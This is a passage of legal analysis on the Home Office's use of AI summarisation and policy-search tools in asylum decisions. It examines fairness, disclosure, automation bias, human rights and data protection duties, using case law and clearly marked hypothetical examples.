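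Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, the minister for asylum, confirmed in a letter of 7 August 2026 that applicants are "not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. The word "specifically" allows the argument that a general privacy notice is enough. The Open Rights Group put the lack of transparency first among its objections in its June briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), and found in October that nothing had changed.

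Applicants can correct the interview record, but it is unclear whether their corrections reach the summary. If a lawyer sends corrections in a separate letter and nobody amends the transcript before running the tool, the summary will repeat a mistake the applicant has already pointed out, without the applicant knowing.

### The argument for notice and disclosure

Allen, Masters and Jackson conclude that applicants have a common law right to know that AI is being used in their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. They consider the Home Office's failure to inform applicants "likely to be unlawful".

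The barristers first argue that an applicant may lose protection from persecution if a caseworker decides the claim on inaccurate information. The Home Office could hardly deny this. But serious consequences only raise the standard of fairness, and the barristers must also explain why meeting that standard requires disclosing the AI summary.

They find one in the applicant's ability to correct the summary. The woman in the invented case who handed out leaflets would see at once that the summary included an arrest she had never described and left out the police visit to her sister's house. Illingworth goes further, arguing that nobody can see an omission without already knowing what should be there, and that the applicant is the person who knows. That is slightly too strong, since a caseworker who reads the whole transcript could also notice the missing visit. But the applicant would notice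 it faster, and would know that it was the most important thing she said that day.

Her advantage has limits. The summary is written for English-speaking officials, so many applicants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check it. Some would also add facts they had forgotten to mention. The caseworker would have to separate these from corrections of the model's errors, because new facts, even if true and important, don't show that the summary was wrong.

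The barristers also rely on a common law principle of transparency. They quote Mr Justice Green in *Justice for Health* (2016), who explained that people need clear notice of a policy or decision so that they can make their case beforehand and challenge the result afterwards. The principle supports telling applicants that the Home Office uses AI, but it gives less support to a right to see the summary, because a summary is neither a policy nor a decision.

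Two other documents also support telling applicants about the AI. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which the UK adopted in 2021, calls for people to know when AI has informed a decision about them. The government's AI Playbook tells departments that they "must ensure" people are aware of an AI system and what it does, so that they can contest its use. It also warns that a department may need a transparent tool to show that its procedure was fair. Applicants can't enforce either document directly, but a judge could use them in deciding what fairness requires.

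The barristers' opinion also makes a weaker argument, citing the 2024 guidance to civil servants on generative AI as proof that the government knows people should be told. The quoted passage tells officials to say where they have used output from these tools, so it is about how officials present their own work. The government had also replaced that guidance before ACS reached every caseworker.

### The cases the barristers compare

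The barristers support their conclusion with four cases, two of them from 2025. None is about generative AI.

In *Roberts*, the Department for Work and Pensions paid more than £500 of Nathan Roberts's Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, to his landlord, who had requested it to cover alleged rent arrears. The department did not tell Mr Roberts about the request or ask for his view, although he disputed the debt and was about to move out. *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* (Garden Court North, 2025), published by his barrister's chambers, describes the case. Mr Justice Fordham held that the department had to tell claimants about such a request and hear from them before making deductions.

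The DWP notified tenants after it had agreed to pay the landlord, and they could then ask it to reconsider, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains. The judge still found the process unlawful. This helps asylum applicants because it shows that a chance to object after a decision does not always make up for the lack of one before it. The DWP later revised its guidance, and in *R (Shakoor) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the High Court noted that the new version appeared to address the criticisms in *Roberts*.

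In *Roberts*, the judge also treated a computer program itself as a policy. No document told DWP staff to leave claimants out. They typed information into the program, which gave them the outcome. Garden Court North concludes that people who challenge such decisions may need to see how the department programmed its computer. ACS directs caseworkers much less, because it gives them a summary rather than an outcome. But its prompt includes instructions on how to present an applicant's evidence, and the Home Office may have settled matters in those instructions that it would otherwise have put in guidance.

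The other 2025 case, *AK*, was against the Home Office, whose Professional Standards Unit investigates immigration detainees' complaints of mistreatment. *High Court Finds Home Office Complaints Process for Immigration Detainees Is Unfair* (2025), by the law firm Duncan Lewis, reports that Mr Justice Sweeting ruled on 1 July 2025 that the unit's process was unfair and that it had been operating an unlawful policy and practice. The barristers cite the case as an example of a failure of disclosure. It shows that judges will apply the duty strictly to the Home Office's internal procedures, but an investigation into a complaint is quite different from a summary of an interview.

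Of the four cases, *Eisai* (2008) involved the most similar technology. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which drugs are worth their cost, had used a spreadsheet model to assess an Alzheimer's drug. It gave the drug's maker a version the company could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version, because the company could not otherwise test the model properly. In *Ames* (2018), the High Court criticised the Legal Aid Agency for withholding the calculator it had used to work out a fee offer for defence barristers in a fraud case.

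These cases show that a public body cannot keep a tool's workings private just because staff use it internally. Judges have ordered disclosure to protect a drug company's sales and a barrister's fee, so an applicant who fears torture has a strong claim to similar treatment. But in *Eisai* and *Ames*, the tool produced figures that the other side could not otherwise test. An asylum applicant already has the transcript and can check any statement in the refusal letter against it. A judge could therefore accept all four decisions and still find that access to the transcript is enough.

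### The Home Office's answer

In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers use the tools "only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny. A lawyer could build a good argument on this brief public defence. The argument would be that the summary is an internal aid and the transcript remains the evidence, which applicants know because they gave it. They can read the transcript, listen to the recording and correct the record, and the caseworker must then review the transcript in full.

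Officials routinely make such aids, including notes and chronologies, and discuss cases with colleagues. They do not normally send any of this to the applicant before deciding. In *Bushell* (1980), a dispute about a motorway, the House of Lords similarly held that a minister did not have to show objectors the advice his own department gave him while he was making up his mind. If a bad note leads a caseworker to a bad reason for refusal, that reason should appear in the refusal letter, and the applicant can answer it on appeal.

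The barristers concede part of this. From what they know of the tools, they do not think caseworkers are handing over their decisions to AI. They also accept that "no issue would arise" under the duty to consider relevant evidence if a caseworker used the summaries as an aid but properly considered all the source material. They do not extend this concession to fairness, but it weakens their fairness argument too, because a summary does less harm if the caseworker has read the source material.

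### Notes or new material?

An ACS summary is more like a colleague's briefing on the interview than a caseworker's own notes, because the caseworker did not write it. *Bushell* suggests that such a briefing can stay internal. But the advice in that case was about forecasting traffic, a technical subject that affected everyone near the road. An ACS summary describes what one person said, and that person can say whether it is accurate. The caseworker could also ask a colleague where in the interview a point came up, whereas the pilot version of ACS gave no references.

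Applicants have nothing to answer in a summary unless it is inaccurate, in which case it may contain an allegation that nobody has put to them. If the caseworker thought the woman had mentioned the invented arrest herself, she would have to explain any contradiction it caused without having seen the sentence responsible. This is very close to the problem Lord Mustill described in *Doody*. The risk is realistic given how many of the sampled summaries failed specialist review, although not every failure involved a false statement.

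The fairness argument is weaker for omissions, though they may do the applicant just as much harm. If the summary leaves out the police visit to her sister, it contains no allegation for her to answer, and the visit is still in the transcript she has seen. Her better complaint would be that the caseworker ignored evidence.

The Home Office's answer is therefore good if caseworkers read the transcript carefully, because they will then find and discard the invented arrest. If they rely on the summary instead, they are in practice using it as the evidence, and the applicant has not seen it. Applicants cannot tell which happened in their own case, and a mistake could seriously harm them, which is a reason to require some disclosure.

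Allen, Masters and Jackson write in a footnote that an AI summary could be invaluable to a judge facing a mass of correspondence before a hearing, partly because the parties could correct any misunderstanding when they met. An asylum applicant has no such opportunity, because the interview is over before ACS writes the summary and the next thing the applicant receives may be the decision.

### Three possible duties

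The barristers argue for both telling applicants about the AI and showing them its summary, but a court could require one without the other. The Home Office's duty could be to tell applicants in general that it uses AI, to tell each applicant how it was used in their case, or to send them the summary before deciding their claim.

A general notice would cost the Home Office almost nothing, because it could add a paragraph to the information booklet it already publishes for asylum applicants, explaining that caseworkers may use AI to summarise interviews and search country information. The notice itself would not correct any errors, but a lawyer who knew about the AI could send in a short statement of the most important facts or ask for the summary.

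The Home Office has already published an evaluation of both tools, so anyone planning to manipulate them can find out that they exist. A notice would mostly inform ordinary applicants. This weakens the possible objection that applicants might phrase their answers to influence the model. The Home Office cited cyber security and the risk of abuse when it refused to publish the ACS prompt. Calling ACS an "additional aide" may explain why the department thinks it has no duty to tell applicants about it, but not what harm telling them would do. Not telling them is the hardest of the department's choices to defend, even if a court might hesitate to overturn an asylum refusal just because a notice was missing.

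With individual notice, an applicant would know whether their caseworker had used ACS, APS or both. Without it, applicants can only guess, because every caseworker has access to both tools but may not use them in every case. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the Open Rights Group's view that the opinion opens the way to challenges by applicants who "believe" AI played a part in their cases.

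To tell applicants, the Home Office would need to add a sentence to a letter and keep a reliable record of which cases involved the tools. It already logs the questions that caseworkers ask APS. It would probably also face more requests and legal challenges, which take up staff time even when they fail. A notice in the refusal letter would help a lawyer look for signs of a bad summary, such as a fact that appears in the letter but not in the transcript. A notice before the decision would be more useful, because the applicant could ask for the summary while the caseworker could still act on a correction.

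Sending the summary to every applicant before the decision would fix the most problems, but it would also take the most time and money. Caseworkers would have to read the replies, and in the pilot ACS saved them only 23 minutes per case. If a third of applicants replied and each reply took 45 minutes to deal with, replies would add an average of 15 minutes per case, reducing the saving to eight minutes. If everyone replied, the tool would take up more caseworker time than it saved. Applicants would also need help from lawyers and interpreters, some of it at public expense.

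The delay could be small. The Home Office could generate the summary soon after the interview and send it with the transcript, which lawyers already check for mistakes. The applicant could then reply while the case was waiting for a caseworker. Sending summaries only to people whom the caseworker intended to refuse would take even less work, but by then the caseworker would have formed a view and might be slow to change it.

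The barristers point out that disclosure would also let people outside the Home Office assess how accurate ACS is. Applicants' corrections would cover far more cases than the specialists' checks do, though they would not be a random sample and some would be mistaken. They might also reveal omissions that do not count as failures on the specialists' marking form.

Showing applicants the summary could also harm them. If someone fails to correct an error, a caseworker might later treat their silence as agreement and use the summary against them. The Home Office would need a clear rule that the summary is not the applicant's statement and that failing to correct it proves nothing.

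Disclosure matters less for APS. Applicants can't correct an account of a whole country as they can an account of their own lives, and the CPINs behind the answers are public. But in *Karanakaran*, Lord Justice Sedley said that asylum decision-makers who draw on their own specialist knowledge must disclose it. By the same reasoning, a caseworker should not refuse a claim because of something found only in an APS answer. They could avoid this by following the tool's references and citing the relevant CPIN passage in the refusal letter, so that the applicant's lawyer can check it.

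## Whether the caseworker has considered the evidence

The Home Office defends both tools by saying that caseworkers read the source material themselves. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, dated 28 April 2026, Alex Norris told MPs that caseworkers must "read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" before deciding. A month earlier, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, he had cited the pilot's finding that caseworkers with ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster. Both statements can be true, but they are in tension because caseworkers saved that time on a document they are supposed to read in full.

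If caseworkers read the transcript properly, a bad summary should do little legal harm. If they don't, an applicant might argue that the caseworker ignored relevant evidence or got a fact wrong. Two broader arguments are that the Home Office adopted the tools without finding out enough about them, and that its assessments lack the rigour that human rights law demands when someone may face torture.

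### What the 23 minutes could mean

The legal opinion for the Open Rights Group argues that if caseworkers had to check every summary against all the source material, it would be "difficult to conceive how any efficiencies would be realised". The barristers therefore suspect that nobody makes caseworkers do this, and that they rely materially on the summaries. Illingworth goes further, writing that there is a saving only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. George Shirley, who directs asylum operations at the Home Office, lent this view some support when he told the radio station LBC that the department had used AI to "try and reduce that fact-finding time".

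The argument assumes that without a summary, caseworkers spend their review time reading the transcript once from start to finish. They may instead read it once to learn what the case is about, take notes, and go back to it when they write the decision. A summary could replace the notes or the second reading while the caseworker still reads every page once. The Home Office says ACS is meant to speed up "(re)familiarisation", which fits this explanation. Some caseworkers in the pilot also said they saved little time because the summary gave no source references. They would have had little need for references unless they were going back to the transcript.

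It is unclear whether caseworkers with ACS had time to read the whole transcript, because the Home Office has not published the average length. A 50-page transcript with 300 words on a page has 15,000 words, which takes just over an hour to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading. The pilot figures imply that these caseworkers spent about 49 minutes, too little time to read it all. But a 30-page transcript would take less than 40 minutes, leaving time for notes.

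The average saving also doesn't show what individual caseworkers did. Everyone may have worked about a third faster, or caseworkers may have skipped the transcript altogether in about a third of cases and worked at the old speed in the rest. The published figures fit both explanations, which would have very different legal consequences. The barristers' suspicion is reasonable, but an average saving of 23 minutes cannot prove it.

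Their argument is weaker for APS. A country document is partly a reference work, and a caseworker who finds the section on the police more quickly has not necessarily skipped anything that matters to the claim. The risk is that the caseworker misses a relevant passage because APS did not point to it.

### The safeguards against skipping the transcript

The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material. But the Home Office has referred to such a requirement in a freedom of information reply and in Norris's answer to Parliament, so the rule seems to exist. It is less clear how the department teaches it, because the Open Rights Group found that ministers and officials had given conflicting accounts of caseworkers' training, and the Home Office refused to release key information about it.

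The department also relies on the design of the tools. Bot Mutiny reports that a spokesperson told WIRED they "cannot be used in isolation". For APS, this includes having to open the full country document, but the Home Office has described no equivalent step for ACS. Caseworkers have to write the decision themselves because ACS does not produce one, but the published description mentions nothing that would stop them writing it from the summary alone.

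The barristers also point out that a caseworker can open a document without reading it. They recommend that the system show where each point in a summary comes from, make caseworkers view the source material and keep an audit trail of each step. An audit trail could show that a caseworker had a long transcript open for only two minutes, though it could not prove that someone had read carefully.

Ministers have pointed to a monthly check on whether caseworkers read all the evidence. According to Illingworth, Norris mentioned it in June 2026 and Anna Turley confirmed six weeks later that the check does not cover the AI summary. An assessor who notices a missing fact therefore cannot tell whether the caseworker copied the omission from ACS. Assessors also have to infer what caseworkers read from what they wrote. A caseworker who relied on an accurate summary and never opened the transcript might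 well pass the check.

The pilot looked for over-reliance only by interviewing caseworkers, 11 for ACS and 10 for APS. None of the ACS interviewees thought the summary had influenced their decisions. The Home Office reported that they also saw no potential for it to do so, because the tool does not replace any stage of the process. That reasoning is poor, because a caseworker can complete every stage and still read the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament more realistically describes AI as giving caseworkers information that "further informs outcomes".

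### Automation bias

People sometimes trust a computer's output too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The barristers cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, which found that the effect depends partly on the user's expertise and how much work it takes to verify the output. Both are relevant to ACS because many caseworkers are new to the job, and checking a summary without page references is slow.

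Automation can lead people to act on a false output, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both errors in a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events but failed to flag a few. They missed about four in ten of the unflagged events, while students who had the same instruments but no aid missed almost none. A caseworker with a summary and a transcript is in a similar position when the summary leaves something out.

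Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of scans rated correctly fell from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from about 82% to about 46% among the most experienced. Because staff turnover is so high, many caseworkers using ACS have had little time to develop the judgement that gave the experienced radiologists some protection.

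Studies of public officials are less alarming. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

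None of these experiments involved interview summaries, and ACS, unlike the mammography system, does not recommend an outcome. The experiments make it plausible that caseworkers will miss what a summary omits, but they do not show how often. The Home Office could measure this by giving caseworkers old cases with a known fact removed from the summary and counting how many mention that fact in their decisions.

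Caseworkers under pressure are more likely to read carelessly, with or without AI. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Chief Inspector found decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" while the Home Office was clearing its backlog. Under such pressure, a good summary could be more valuable to a caseworker who would otherwise have skimmed the transcript, but it is also harder to assume that caseworkers will correct a bad one.

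### An invented case: the missing detention

Suppose a man tells his interviewer he went to three demonstrations against his government. In answer 87 of 140, he says soldiers held him for nine days after the second one and beat him. The summary reads: "The applicant attended anti-government demonstrations and fears the army because of his political opinions." It leaves out the detention and the beating, but a specialist could still give it a pass on the Home Office's marking form because every word is accurate.

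The detention may be the most important fact in the claim. Under paragraph 339K of the Immigration Rules, past persecution is a serious indication that someone's fear is well founded, unless there are good reasons to think it will not happen again.

A caseworker who reads the transcript carefully will find answer 87. They may then believe the man and grant asylum, or refuse and explain why they do not believe him. He might have good grounds to dispute the refusal, but the omission from the summary would not be one of them. The barristers' concession about caseworkers who properly consider the source material covers this situation.

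If the caseworker reads only the summary, they may write in the refusal, "You attended demonstrations, but you have not claimed that the authorities ever detained you." The man did claim that he was detained, and the caseworker would have refused him without considering the evidence.

The caseworker might also read the transcript with the summary in mind, slowing down at the demonstrations and skimming answer 87. They could then honestly say that they had read the transcript. The result for the man is the same, since they did not consider his detention. Research on automation bias makes this outcome the most plausible, and an audit trail might not show it.

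### Ignoring relevant evidence

The most direct challenge to the refusal is that the caseworker failed to consider relevant evidence. *Karanakaran* requires caseworkers to take everything material into account, and a nine-day detention by the army is plainly material. In *YH (Iraq)* (2010), the Court of Appeal said asylum decision-makers must show in their reasoning that they have properly considered "every factor which might tell in favour of an applicant". The caseworker can still reject the applicant's account or give it little weight.

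The barristers add that it is not enough for an AI tool to have taken something into account if the caseworker has not. The Home Office could not defend the refusal by showing that ACS had processed the whole transcript, including answer 87.

The man's lawyer would begin with the refusal letter. If the caseworker discusses the demonstrations in detail but never mentions the detention, the lawyer can argue that they overlooked it. The argument is stronger if the letter follows the wording or order of the summary. Refusal letters often cite the applicant's interview answers by number. The pilot version of ACS did not supply those numbers, so a letter full of them suggests that the caseworker opened the transcript, though their absence is weak evidence that the caseworker did not.

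It is difficult to prove that a caseworker overlooked evidence, because caseworkers do not have to mention every fact and commonly write that they have considered all the evidence. Judges may accept that statement unless something in the letter or the file contradicts it. The lawyer also may not know that ACS produced a summary, and cannot compare the letter with a summary they have not seen. The challenge is therefore strongest where the omitted fact is so important that any caseworker who had noticed it would have discussed it. Omitting a less dramatic detail, such as a neighbour's warning, might affect the decision just as much but be harder to challenge.

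### What earlier cases allow

Public officials relied on other people's summaries long before generative AI. The courts have allowed this, within limits, in cases the barristers do not cite.

In *Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1967), a board was deciding which areas would supply milk and cream to which dairy companies. A committee of its members held the hearing, and the board adopted the committee's recommendations without seeing the evidence or a proper account of it. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from New Zealand, set the decision aside because the board had not heard the people affected. It accepted that an accurate summary of the evidence and arguments might be enough in some circumstances. But it suggested that a board could suitably let others hold the hearing where the credibility of witnesses was not in issue.

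That qualification matters in asylum cases, which often depend on whether the caseworker believes the applicant. The applicant's exact words, their hesitations and the order in which the facts emerge can all affect credibility. A short summary removes most of these details, while the transcript removes far fewer.

*R (National Association of Health Stores) v Secretary of State for Health* (2005) concerned a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage. The health stores complained that officials had not told the minister that a leading expert opposed the ban. They lost because the omission was not serious enough to make the decision unlawful. But Lord Justice Sedley rejected the idea that ministers automatically know whatever their officials know. A minister may work from a summary, as long as it includes everything the law requires the minister to consider.

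He drew on an Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), where the omission was serious enough. A mining company had written to the government to correct a misunderstanding about how a land grant would affect it. Officials left this out of their briefing, and the minister approved the grant. The High Court of Australia held that the minister had failed to consider something he was bound to consider, even though the letters were in his department's files. Likewise, a caseworker who relies only on a summary that omits the man's detention has failed to consider it, even if it appears in the transcript.

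Based on these cases, the Home Office could argue as a fallback that a caseworker who reads a complete and accurate summary has considered the evidence, even without reading every page of the transcript. But ministers take so many decisions that they have to rely on briefings, whereas examining an individual's evidence is a caseworker's main job. The officials who brief a minister are also accountable for what they leave out. And the Home Office has told Parliament that caseworkers must read everything, so it would have to defend a practice it says it does not allow. In any case, this argument would not help the Home Office when the summary omits a material fact.

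A more radical objection would be that the caseworker has handed the decision to the AI. Public bodies generally cannot give away a power Parliament has given them, and whoever holds the power must use independent judgement. The barristers do not think caseworkers are handing over decisions on present information, though they say that could change depending on how caseworkers use the tools. This concession is sensible because someone who relies too heavily on a summary has still decided the claim, though perhaps on an incomplete view of the evidence.

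### Getting a fact wrong

A court can also overturn a decision based on a mistake of fact that made it unfair. The Court of Appeal set out the usual conditions in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), which concerned two asylum seekers:

- There was a mistake about an existing fact, which can include a mistake about what evidence was available.
- The true position was uncontentious and could be objectively verified.
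- The applicant and their advisers were not responsible for the mistake.
- The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though it need not have been decisive.

The fact must be uncontentious, which is a problem if the Home Office disputes that soldiers detained the man and he has no documents to prove it. But nobody can reasonably dispute that he *said* they did, because his answer is in the transcript and probably on the recording. His lawyer should therefore argue that the caseworker was wrong about his evidence, which avoids having to prove the detention at this stage. The sentence "you have not claimed that the authorities ever detained you" makes this easy because it is about what he claimed.

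The same approach works well for invented details, such as the arrest in the case of the woman who handed out leaflets, because the transcript will show that she never mentioned being arrested. She is not responsible for a mistake in a summary she has never seen. Her position could be harder if the mistake was already in the transcript and she did not correct it when she had the chance.

This ground is less useful when the caseworker doesn't mention the missing fact, because there may be no false statement to challenge. The lawyer would then do better to argue that the caseworker ignored relevant evidence. The barristers infer from the pilot's failure rate that there is a "significant risk" of decisions based on material errors of fact. This is a fair criticism of the system, but a court considering one refusal would need to find an error in that refusal.

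### Finding out enough before using the tools

A public body must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. This is called the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 House of Lords case. The relevant decision here is the Home Office's choice to introduce ACS and APS, so a successful challenge could affect the tools themselves, whether or not any particular summary was wrong.

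The barristers believe the duty is heightened because asylum claims involve such fundamental rights. They say the Home Office needed to measure how often each tool produced inaccurate text, assess the effect on the quality of decisions, look for bias and consider whether something else would save time as effectively before adopting the tools. They say it should then have kept monitoring all of this after the rollout. They also argue that the department must rationally consider what it finds.

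The Home Office ran pilots, which is more than many organisations do before introducing new software, but the pilots did not measure the accuracy of APS or the effect of a flawed ACS summary on a decision. If the department went ahead without fixing the limitations its own evaluation identified, its reasons should be in its internal papers.

There is also little sign that it considered alternatives. The barristers suggest rewriting the country documents with better headings, or using a tool that labels the transcript and gives the paragraph numbers where the applicant describes torture. In the invented case, such an index might also have missed answer 87, but it would not give the caseworker a fluent account that seemed complete, so they would have to open the transcript to learn what the applicant said. Verfassungsblog's *What "Real Risk" Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination*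 (2025), by Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen, suggests that AI could instead prompt decision-makers to look again at parts of a case that people commonly overlook.

The main weakness of a *Tameside* challenge is that courts give public bodies a lot of freedom to choose their inquiries. In *Balajigari* (2019), another case against the Home Office, the Court of Appeal summarised the law: a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not just because further inquiries would have been sensible. The barristers' list describes good practice, and a judge might well find that the Home Office could lawfully do less.

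One such challenge succeeded in 2024, when the High Court found that the Lord Chancellor had made inadequate inquiries before setting fees for criminal legal aid work. The live checks have also strengthened the case against the Home Office since the barristers wrote their opinion. The department now knows how many of the sampled summaries failed its specialists' checks, and it has stopped testing APS. It may be easier to show that the Home Office acted unreasonably by carrying on without investigating those failures than by starting when it did. The strongest evidence would be a document showing that officials knew caseworkers were skipping transcripts and did nothing about it.

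### Article 3

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The prohibition is absolute, so no gain in efficiency can justify a breach. A state must not remove someone when there are substantial grounds for believing they would face a real risk of such treatment, and it must assess that risk independently and rigorously. The European Court of Human Rights applied these principles in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) and *Ilias and Ahmed v Hungary* (2019).

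The barristers think that relying on AI to determine claims would breach Article 3, but that using it with proper safeguards and a human decision-maker would not necessarily do so. ACS and APS fall between these two uses. In the barristers' view, the Home Office's assessments are unlikely to be rigorous enough if the tools create a risk that caseworkers will overlook material facts and no adequate safeguard reduces that risk.

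Omissions are especially dangerous under the "real risk" standard because an applicant does not have to show that torture is more likely than not, so a single fact can change the answer. Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen argue on Verfassungsblog that language models may never be suited to assessing such risks in individual cases, partly because developers generally build them in ways that favour an invented answer over an admission of uncertainty. The Home Office does not ask either tool to assess risk. But if a summary turns "I think they were soldiers" into "they were soldiers", or leaves the men out because the applicant was unsure, the caseworker loses information about the uncertainty they have to weigh.

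In the invented case, the man would argue that a caseworker who missed his detention had not rigorously assessed the danger he faced. He could rely on the same evidence as for his other arguments. Article 3 would add most to a challenge to the whole system, because a public body must not adopt a policy that exposes people to a significant risk of prohibited treatment. Such a risk is difficult to prove. The House of Lords accepted the principle in *Munjaz* (2005), a case about the seclusion of psychiatric patients, but upheld the hospital's policy. Lawyers challenging ACS would need evidence that caseworkers miss its errors and wrongly refuse claims as a result, and nobody has published any.

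They would also have to address the right of appeal. The barristers count a "robust appeals process" among the safeguards that could make the use of AI compatible with Article 3. If the man cannot be removed until a judge has heard him describe his nine days in detention, the Home Office can argue that the procedure as a whole was rigorous even though its caseworker's decision was not. This defence depends on whether he can appeal in time and get enough help to present his case properly.

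## Data protection: notice, access, accuracy and correction

Asylum applicants have legal rights over the records the Home Office keeps about them, even when a caseworker reads every page and reaches the right decision. These rights come from the UK GDPR, the UK's post-Brexit version of the EU data protection regulation, and the Data Protection Act 2018. The barristers who advised the Open Rights Group argue that the Home Office breaks this law if it does not tell applicants that it will use the ACS tool, if the summary is inaccurate, or if applicants cannot see and correct it. Their case is strongest on accuracy and correction, and weaker on notice because the notice rules mainly concern why an organisation uses someone's data, not which software it uses.

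### Why an interview summary is personal data

Personal data is information about an identifiable living person, so a summary on an applicant's file qualifies. Much of it also falls into the special categories that Article 9 of the UK GDPR protects more strictly, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. These categories overlap heavily with the grounds for refugee status, so applicants can hardly explain why they fled without revealing such information. The man who told his interviewer that soldiers beat him after a demonstration revealed his politics and perhaps something about his health.

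An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use special category data. The Home Office relies on "substantial public interest" when it considers asylum claims, according to its general privacy notice, *Borders, immigration and citizenship*. That ground covers only necessary processing. An applicant could argue that using ACS is unnecessary because caseworkers decided claims for decades without it. The argument would probably fail, since the Home Office has to use interview evidence to decide claims and courts usually read "necessary" as reasonably necessary rather than indispensable. The department would find it harder to meet that test if ACS saved little time or misreported many interviews.

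### The Dutch immigration files

Article 15 gives people a right to their personal data, but not necessarily to every document that mentions them. The Home Office could use this distinction to argue that an ACS summary is an internal working paper. Its best authority would be *YS and others*, a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the barristers do not discuss in their section on data protection.

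In that case, Dutch officials who drafted decisions on residence permits also wrote a "minute" explaining each draft to a colleague. The minute contained the applicant's personal details, their statements and an analysis of how the law applied to them. Officials used to hand over minutes on request, but had stopped, partly because of the work involved, by the time three applicants asked for theirs.

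The court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data, even where officials repeated them in the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. People have a right of access so that they can check whether information about them is accurate and have mistakes corrected. An applicant can use this right to check a date of birth or a report of what they said. Someone who disagrees with the legal analysis needs to challenge the decision instead.

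This reasoning supports disclosure of an ordinary ACS summary, because such a summary most resembles the part of the minute that recorded the applicant's statements. The same court took a broad view of personal data in *Nowak* (2017), holding that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's data. Both rulings date from before the UK left the EU's legal system, and UK courts still generally follow such rulings.

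A summary that commented on the applicant's credibility would be a harder case. If ACS wrote that an account of two demonstrations was inconsistent, the Home Office could argue that the comment was analysis, while the applicant could compare it to the examiner's comments in *Nowak*. Nobody outside the department can tell whether ACS produces such comments, because the prompt is secret. The right of access probably would not cover a caseworker's own note on whether the facts meet the legal test for refugee status.

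The Home Office might also use *YS* to argue that the interview transcript is enough. The court said in that case that the Dutch officials did not have to hand over the minute itself if they gave the applicant a full and intelligible summary of the data in it. But an arrest that the model invented would appear only in the ACS summary, not in the transcript. The UK GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their data, which was not in the older directive that the court was applying.

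APS answers describe countries, so they are not usually the applicant's personal data. A caseworker's question might be personal data, though, if it included details of the case and the Home Office could link it to the applicant.

### What the privacy notice tells applicants

Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data from someone must tell them what it will use the data for, the legal basis for that use, and who will receive the data, or at least what kinds of recipient. Article 5 adds a general duty to handle data fairly and transparently.

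The Home Office relies on its general privacy notice to provide this information. In the October 2023 version, written several months before the first ACS pilot, it says that it uses personal information to decide asylum claims but does not mention AI or interview summaries. It comes closest when it warns that "parts of our processing may involve degrees of automation", then assures readers that a trained officer or caseworker will always make complex or adverse decisions. The Home Office has revised the notice twice in 2026. Its log of changes lists new text on how long it keeps data, how to get a copy and how to complain, but nothing about AI.

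The barristers argue that this silence breaches Article 13, which requires an explanation of the purposes of processing. The Home Office has a good argument that its purpose is to decide the claim, which applicants know, and that using a new tool does not change that purpose. Article 13 does not expressly require an organisation to list its software.

The general duty of transparency gives applicants a better argument. Someone who reads about "degrees of automation" might imagine a computer sorting application forms, but would not guess that a language model writes a new account of what they said about being tortured. The Home Office may also have told applicants too little about who receives their data. Its examples of outside organisations include visa centres, detention contractors and helplines, but no company that supplies AI or cloud computing, although Microsoft and Amazon reportedly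 run the systems behind ACS. The department could reply that it never meant its examples to be a complete list.

Other parts of government have been more open. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, tells taxpayers in the AI section of its privacy notice that its use of AI does not replace human judgement, according to Tax Journal's *HMRC update privacy notice*. A similar paragraph from the Home Office would probably satisfy data protection law on this point, even if the common law duty of fairness required the Home Office to tell each applicant separately.

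### Accuracy

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use it for.

The Home Office could reasonably excuse a slightly wrong date in a summary by arguing that the summary is meant only to orientate the caseworker and need not be perfect, and that the caseworker will find any mistake by checking the transcript. That argument would be a weak excuse for an invented arrest.

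The department will also find it hard to show that it has taken every reasonable step. Specialists read every summary during the pilot but now check only a small sample. Reading them all might cost too much, but adding page references or letting applicants check the summaries would cost less. When a specialist fails a summary because it contradicts the transcript, the Home Office knows it holds inaccurate data about a particular person. It must then correct or delete that summary as well as count it in its statistics.

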